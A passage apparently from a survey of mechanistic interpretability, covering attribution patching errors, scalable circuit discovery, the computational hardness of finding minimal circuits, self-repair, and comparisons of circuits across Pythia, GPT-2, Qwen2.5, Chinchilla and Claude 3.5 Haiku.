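Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these three passes to estimate the effect of every edge, then kept the edges with the largest estimates. Their method matched the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. ACDC also needs far more than three passes, because it tests each edge once and the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of components. They write that ACDC's computation grows exponentially with the number of components, which overstates the growth.

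The individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. A rough estimate can still be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, and Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the edges kept by the first selection. Attribution patching also can't use the KL divergence as its score, because the divergence from the unmodified model starts at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is also zero.

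The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, but attention often doesn't. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher, which gives it 99.75% of the attention. Its share hardly responds to small changes in the scores, so the gradient predicts that lowering its score by 8 would reduce its share by only 2 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 12%.

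Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this kind of error hides many important queries and keys. They fixed it by recalculating the attention shares exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less than two extra runs. Other components are missed because their direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total almost zero. To find these components, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time.

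Some researchers use attribution patching as a first filter, then check the highest-ranked components with real patches. This catches overestimated effects, but a component whose effect is greatly underestimated may never get checked. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### Whether the estimates get worse in larger models

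Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They wrote the true effect of a patch as

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Most of its error comes from the second, which depends on how all the later layers respond. Correcting only for the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function made matters worse, with errors above 750%.

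The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrected figures include the second term, calculated in five small steps.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Mary and John | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 23.3% |
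| Later year | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Recalling facts | Pythia 410M | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Recalling facts | Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The accuracy of attribution patching depended much more on the task than on the size of the model. On the sentences with two names, the uncorrected error was between 15% and 22% in all five models tested, so there is no sign that the method becomes less accurate as models grow, at least up to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions it was inaccurate in every model, and the correction hardly helped.

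Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect on the task with names, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction needs separate backward passes for each head, unlike the original estimate. Zhang and Wang therefore compute a warning score from the size of the second term relative to the first, and correct only the heads with high scores. In GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, a one-step correction of all the heads took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours of GPU time per task. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, would have taken about 25 days.

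### Large sets of features

Searching for circuits among the features of a learned dictionary is even harder because there are so many features. If two layers each have a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, there are about 1.2 quadrillion possible connections between them.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features' activations on many texts and tries to predict those in a later layer, $Z_j$, from those in an earlier one, $Z_i$. It looks for the table of connections $A$ that minimises

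$$\lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term is the error and the second is a sparsity penalty. Here the penalty sets most of the connections to zero.

They tested a version for ordinary components on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per transformer, compared with 49.1 for a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. It made about as many mistakes, with 3.2 wrong or missing edges against 3.0.

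For dictionary features, Yin and colleagues used a task in which a model must identify someone's profession from a short biography without relying on gender. They used CircuitLasso to look for the features that influenced the prediction, so that a person could pick out and remove those related to gender. The comparison method, SHIFT, finds such features by activation patching.

| Model | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | Speed-up |
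|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 258 seconds | 37 seconds | 7.1-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B | 371 seconds | 47 seconds | 7.9-fold |
| Gemma 2 9B | 908 seconds | 107 seconds | 8.5-fold |

The time saving grows slightly with model size, but the times don't include the human work of reading the features. The task also uses features from only one layer, so it doesn't show that the method can map a circuit through a large model.

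CircuitLasso finds features that vary together, but one may not cause the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of words just occur together in the texts. Intervening on the hunger feature could have tested the link, but the method is fast because it avoids interventions.

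### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A faster method for scoring edges doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem mathematically for networks made only of MLP layers. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

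They proved that this question is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers.

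Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is even harder, because just checking a candidate circuit is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why a circuit can match the model on a set of test prompts but fail on others.

An easier goal is what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. It can be found by removing neurons one by one until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back. That neuron is essential to the circuit, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. ACDC removes edges in a similar way, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it finds circuits of this type. That would explain both its successes and the unnecessary parts in its results.

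These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Programs for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and researchers can translate the question about a single input into a form those programs accept. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit. The proofs apply to small networks as well as large ones, but in a network with a dozen neurons, a computer can try all 4,096 subsets.

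### Self-repair

Most of these methods judge a component by the effect of removing or changing it. Self-repair makes this measure misleading. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but when it is removed, later components add 1.5 more than before. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the head looks a quarter as important as it was. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example of self-repair.

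In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation has already reduced that score, these layers lower it less, which makes up for part of the loss.

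This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout could explain backups, because a model trained with it has to work with parts missing, but this model's self-repair needs another explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, leaving the correct token's logit higher than before.

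One cause they found is that the model divides the residual stream by a number reflecting its overall size before applying the final matrix. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a token's score, the other components contribute 8, and the model divides by 10, giving a score of 1. Removing the head would lower the score to 0.8 if the divisor stayed the same. But the stream is now smaller, so the model may divide by 9.5 instead, and the score falls only to 0.84. This repairs about a fifth of the loss, although no other component has changed what it does. In their experiments, this effect repaired up to about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

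The other cause involves small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output. When the head is removed, they counteract less, much like the late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation for self-repair, that each layer improves a running prediction of the next token. Later layers would then correct an error whether it came from an ablation or from the text.

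McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in one model. Rushing and Nanda found it in models of different sizes, which shows that it is widespread, but neither paper shows that it gets stronger as models grow. A larger model has more components that could compensate for damage, but they don't necessarily compensate for a larger share of it.

The cancelling effects that Kramár and colleagues found in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model look similar. They patched neurons while the model named the country a city belongs to. For two neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated, the direct effect on the output was 5 and 12 times the total effect, because later layers cancelled most of it. Such cases were unusual, and the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

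Path patching can measure a component's direct effect without later components compensating, but it leaves out the component's effects through them. Researchers can instead remove a component together with its possible backups, but they need to know what those backups are. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any $k$ components from a given set is hard in general, though manageable if the set is small.

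### Several explanations for one network

A search can also find many circuits that perform the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

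Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from known algorithms and looking for parts of the network whose activations matched the steps. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could check for each input whether it is the only 1. They found 159 perfect matches between the network and two different algorithms.

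More data could not have ruled out any of these circuits, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all 85 circuits get all four right. In a language model, new inputs can sometimes help distinguish between explanations. For example, Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender showed that some pruned circuits used a rule the full model didn't rely on. But a language model also has vastly more possible circuits, too many to list. The XOR result shows that an explanation with a perfect score can still have rivals, but not how many to expect in a larger model.

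The usual tests for circuits don't guarantee a single answer either. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined Wang and colleagues' three tests: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They constructed circuits that pass all three but contain a smaller circuit that also passes. In other cases, removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. The circuits programmers had built by hand behaved as a circuit should, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

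Defenders of the method reply that a circuit is a useful explanation if it correctly predicts what the model will do and shows how to change it, even if a second circuit does the same. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and add that anyone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation will need stricter criteria.

The reply works for a task with a known set of inputs. It is weaker when researchers want to know how a model will behave in untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every test so far can make different predictions there. Testing circuits inside the full model should rule out some rivals, since a circuit that works on its own may have little influence when the rest of the network is running.

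### Behaviour that takes many tokens

Nearly all of these methods explain how a model chooses a single token. But much of what people want to understand about language models, such as how they carry out a plan, happens over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Longer text means more activations to search, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token position. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A prompt 100 times as long would produce about 270 billion.

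Generating a long answer also breaks the comparison that patching relies on. In a single prediction, the researcher changes one activation and the text stays the same. In a long answer, the change may lead the model to choose a different token, which then becomes part of the input for every later token. Even if a patch has only a 1% chance of changing each token, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying the same. After the first difference, the patched and original answers may no longer have matching positions to compare.

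Gradients don't solve this problem. The model selects one token based on its probabilities, and a tiny change in an activation usually leaves that token the same but occasionally switches it to another. An ordinary gradient can't pass through this abrupt switch, so attribution patching can't trace effects past a newly generated token. If the model samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the researcher also has to generate many answers to separate the effect of a patch from chance.

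It is also often unclear what to measure. In the Mary and John example, the score is the difference between the logits for the two names. An answer that contains a plan has no such pair of tokens, and the same plan can be worded in many ways. Someone has to judge each answer, and the circuit found will depend on how they judge it.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping a finished answer fixed and asking why the model gave each token in it a high probability. This turns one long behaviour into many single predictions, each with its own circuit. But it can't show what the model would have written after an early change, which researchers studying a plan usually want to know.

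*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about them may widen as models grow, partly because they develop reasoning that researchers can't yet trace. This warning is a judgement rather than a measured result. Long answers are also hard to analyse more because of their length than because of the number of parameters, so a small model that writes a thousand tokens poses most of the same problems.

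## The same circuits compared across model sizes

Searching a large model would take less work if researchers already knew from a small one which circuit to look for. Several groups have traced how models of different sizes perform the same tasks to see how well this works.

### Four tasks in the Pythia family

Pythia models suit this comparison because models of all sizes learned from the same data, and saved copies from throughout training are public. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked how models performed four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. Two of the tasks had already been studied in GPT-2 small. One is choosing the right name to complete a sentence about two people, and the other is completing the year a war ended so that it isn't earlier than the year the war began. The other two tasks are choosing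 a pronoun that fits a name and a verb that agrees with its subject. They tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. For each saved copy, they scored every connection using a form of attribution patching, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

All the models except the weakest learned the tasks at similar points in training and ended up about equally good at them. Each type of component also appeared at a similar point across models. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Extra size helped only up to a point, and on the task with names, the two largest models learned more slowly than the medium-sized ones.

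Different heads can do the same job at different points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps with such handovers, but they didn't test this.

Researchers scored each step of the algorithm to find out whether it had changed along with the heads. For each step, they ablated the heads that should perform it and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. The final step, in which heads promote the right name or suppress the wrong one, scored above 70%, and the earlier steps generally scored above 50%. The scores stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good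 evidence that the algorithm stays broadly the same, although a score just above 50% means that heads outside the description account for almost half of a step's effect.

The circuits differ in some details. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right name, but similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one.

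Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with so few points, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.6 about a fifth of the time. The correlation was positive for all four tasks, but it doesn't measure how fast circuits grow. A circuit that doubles in size while the model grows fortyfold would be much easier to map than one that also grows fortyfold.

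Tigges and colleagues chose these tasks because even small models can do them, which makes the comparison possible but also makes similar circuits more likely. If a model with 160 million parameters already picks names well, one with 2.8 billion doesn't need a more complicated method. The results show that adding parameters needn't make a simple algorithm unrecognisable, but they leave open how complicated the circuits are for abilities that only larger models have. The researchers think the results may well differ for harder tasks, because there are more ways to solve them.

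### Using one model's circuit to correct another

A circuit that carries over to a larger model should help predict that model's errors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers to GPT-2 small's 12. They first repeated the search for the Mary-and-John circuit and found all the same types of head. The negative mover head has a more useful role in the larger model, where it attends to the repeated name, lowers that name's score, and contributes more to the right answer than any other head.

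In a different task, GPT-2 medium is given a prompt that lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The circuit for this task shared 25 of 32 important heads with the circuit for names. Early heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, "content gatherer" heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question refers to, and the mover heads copy a colour to the output.

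The S-inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the first task, were also active in this one. But they spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't improve the model's answers. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better if these heads attended to the wrong colours. When they forced three of the heads, along with the negative mover head, to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

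This intervention is more useful as a test of the circuit than as a practical repair, because someone has to tell the heads which colours are wrong. Redirecting only the negative mover to the wrong answers raised accuracy to 78.1%, but this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so the change should help whether or not the rest of the circuit is correct. Redirecting only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence because these heads work mainly through the movers. The movers then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected if the circuit is correct.

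Merullo and colleagues also took a preliminary look at two larger versions of GPT-2, comparing the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, at least five of GPT-2 XL's top heads for the names task behaved the same way on the colours task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, although they weren't among the ten most important heads for that task.

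Part of the decline may come from counting ten heads in both models, even though GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. If the trend is real, researchers studying a larger model will be able to apply what they learn about a type of head to other tasks, but they will have to find the particular heads again for each task.

### Heads that share keys and values

Two models of the same size can also differ in how their attention heads work. In the original transformer design, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each has its own queries. This saves memory when a model generates text, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

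If a layer has $h$ heads and $n$ shared sets, each set serves $r = h/n$ heads. Numbering both from zero, head $i$ computes

$$\text{output}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key, and the softmax turns the scores into attention shares. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has 28 heads and four sets in each layer, so $r$ is 7. Heads 0 to 6 can look for different things, but they all compare their queries with the same keys and copy from the same values. Removing those values silences all seven heads.

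Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design affects circuits more than a model's size does. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, using facts that all three models in a family could recall. He removed attention heads one after another, starting with the most important. The table shows how many he had to remove before the model lost 80% of its performance.

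| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads. This fits the results on tasks with names and facts, but two of the three Qwen models needed six heads removed on the repeated-token task.

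The counts also aren't directly comparable between the families, because each removal silences one head in Pythia but six or seven in Qwen. In individual heads, the count for the names is six or seven in Qwen, higher than in any of the Pythia models. On repeated tokens, six removals in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could silence as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in the Pythia model of similar size. Qwen remains clearly more concentrated only on facts, with six or seven heads compared with 50 or more in Pythia.

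Even the result for facts depends on which facts one tests. When Venkatesh used all the facts Pythia 6.9B got right, instead of only those the smaller Pythia models also got right, it took four removals rather than 93. In Qwen, the choice of facts made no difference, and the same head was the most important in both tests. This consistency would help anyone monitoring a circuit, because the part to watch would stay the same.

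Venkatesh also reports a sudden change between the two smaller Qwen models. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. The most important head for names moved from the last layer to the first. He calls this a phase transition, in which a circuit collapses to a single bottleneck once the model is large enough.

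Three models are too few to establish a threshold, since the smallest may differ from the others by chance. The paper also reports inconsistent numbers for that model, with eight removals for facts in the text but one in the table.

The first-layer heads may not belong to a circuit for names or facts at all. Every later layer depends on the first, and in the two larger models that layer was critical for both tasks, as one would expect if its heads do some general job, like the adders in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording damaged. As a control for the names task, Venkatesh removed random heads in middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that removing just any head doesn't break the model, but removing these first-layer heads might still ruin its performance on any text.

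Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to keep a task working, whereas Venkatesh counted the removals needed to stop it. The two counts can differ because a chain of 50 components can fail when any one is missing, but a researcher would still have to understand all 50 to explain it. Pythia's circuits can therefore grow by the first measure while the number of removals needed to stop the names task falls from five to three.

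The two families also differ in their training data, tokens and training methods. To test facts, Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. He accepts that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Still, the Pythia results alone count against a simple rule that circuits spread out as models grow. On facts, the smallest Pythia model needed the most heads removed, 135 of 144.

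### A task that only the large model can do

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, a task that small models fail. It chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard set of exam questions. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, because the smaller models still couldn't pick the right letter when a question simply asked which option contained a given word.

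The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter, but not how it works out the answer. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could calculate each one's direct contribution to the four letters' scores in a single run. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they patched the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the answer for the first question.

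The most informative group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. The letter contains no information about the text that follows it, because a transformer passes information only forwards. Other heads therefore attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Among the other 45 components, several much cruder heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer is.

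Lieberum and colleagues then examined what information the correct letter heads use. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be the same distance apart, so the result suggests that the heads encode little more than which of the four letters is which.

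The heads use the three dimensions to represent an item's place in the list, such as "second", partly in a general way and partly in a way tied to the usual labels A, B, C and D. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made little difference. But when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Nobody could use this explanation to predict what the model would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

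The study shows that the basic tools still work in a model about 560 times the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers located a small set of components at the end of the circuit and showed where those components attend. The tools were less useful for explaining what information the components use, and the researchers left most of the earlier circuit unexplored. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

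Only the largest model can do the task, so the study can't compare its circuit with a smaller model's or show whether size made it harder to understand. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. If they are right, a small model trained on many such questions should learn the task, and researchers could then compare its circuit with the large model's.

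### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph uses features, rather than whole heads and layers, to show how a model produces one answer. Anthropic researchers described the method in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

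The method starts with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features. In the version used here, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

It doesn't imitate the model perfectly. For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features miss, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. With those fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product of the first feature's activation $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s \to t}$:

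$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions it receives. If "Texas" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and "capital" contributes 2, the total is 5. The researchers draw these contributions as connections in a graph, remove the least influential parts, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the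 Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They write that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The published examples are successes, so they show that Haiku sometimes reasons in readable steps but can't be used to estimate how often.

Copying the attention patterns is one of the main reasons for failure, because the graph then can't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the text after the letter B, but the graph didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues could follow attention to the right letter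 but had no readable features to explain the match. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Error nodes can hide the rest of a computation. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names switch off. Explaining why it makes up an answer about a partly familiar name requires knowing why those features are inactive.

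The graphs are also hard to read. Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the pruned graph often still has tens of thousands of connections.

Transcoders take more computation to train as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a single high-end GPU would take about 210 hours for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters but requires about 18 times as much computation, partly because they assume its transcoder would have 2.5 times as many features and train on three times as much text.

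A larger model may be easier to describe in some respects. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and measured how many features were active in two versions of the same text. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. If one feature for "small" works in three languages, a researcher has to describe it only once. But this comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size.

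Work in 2026 has tried to make tracing take less computation and extend it to other kinds of models. Tassis and Crovella (2026) trace circuits from a single run of the original model, without patching or a transcoder, by identifying the signals that cause each head to attend to a particular token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that processes images as well as text, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph. AI agents like Goodfire's could take over much of this work, but they can't recover a step that the graph leaves out.
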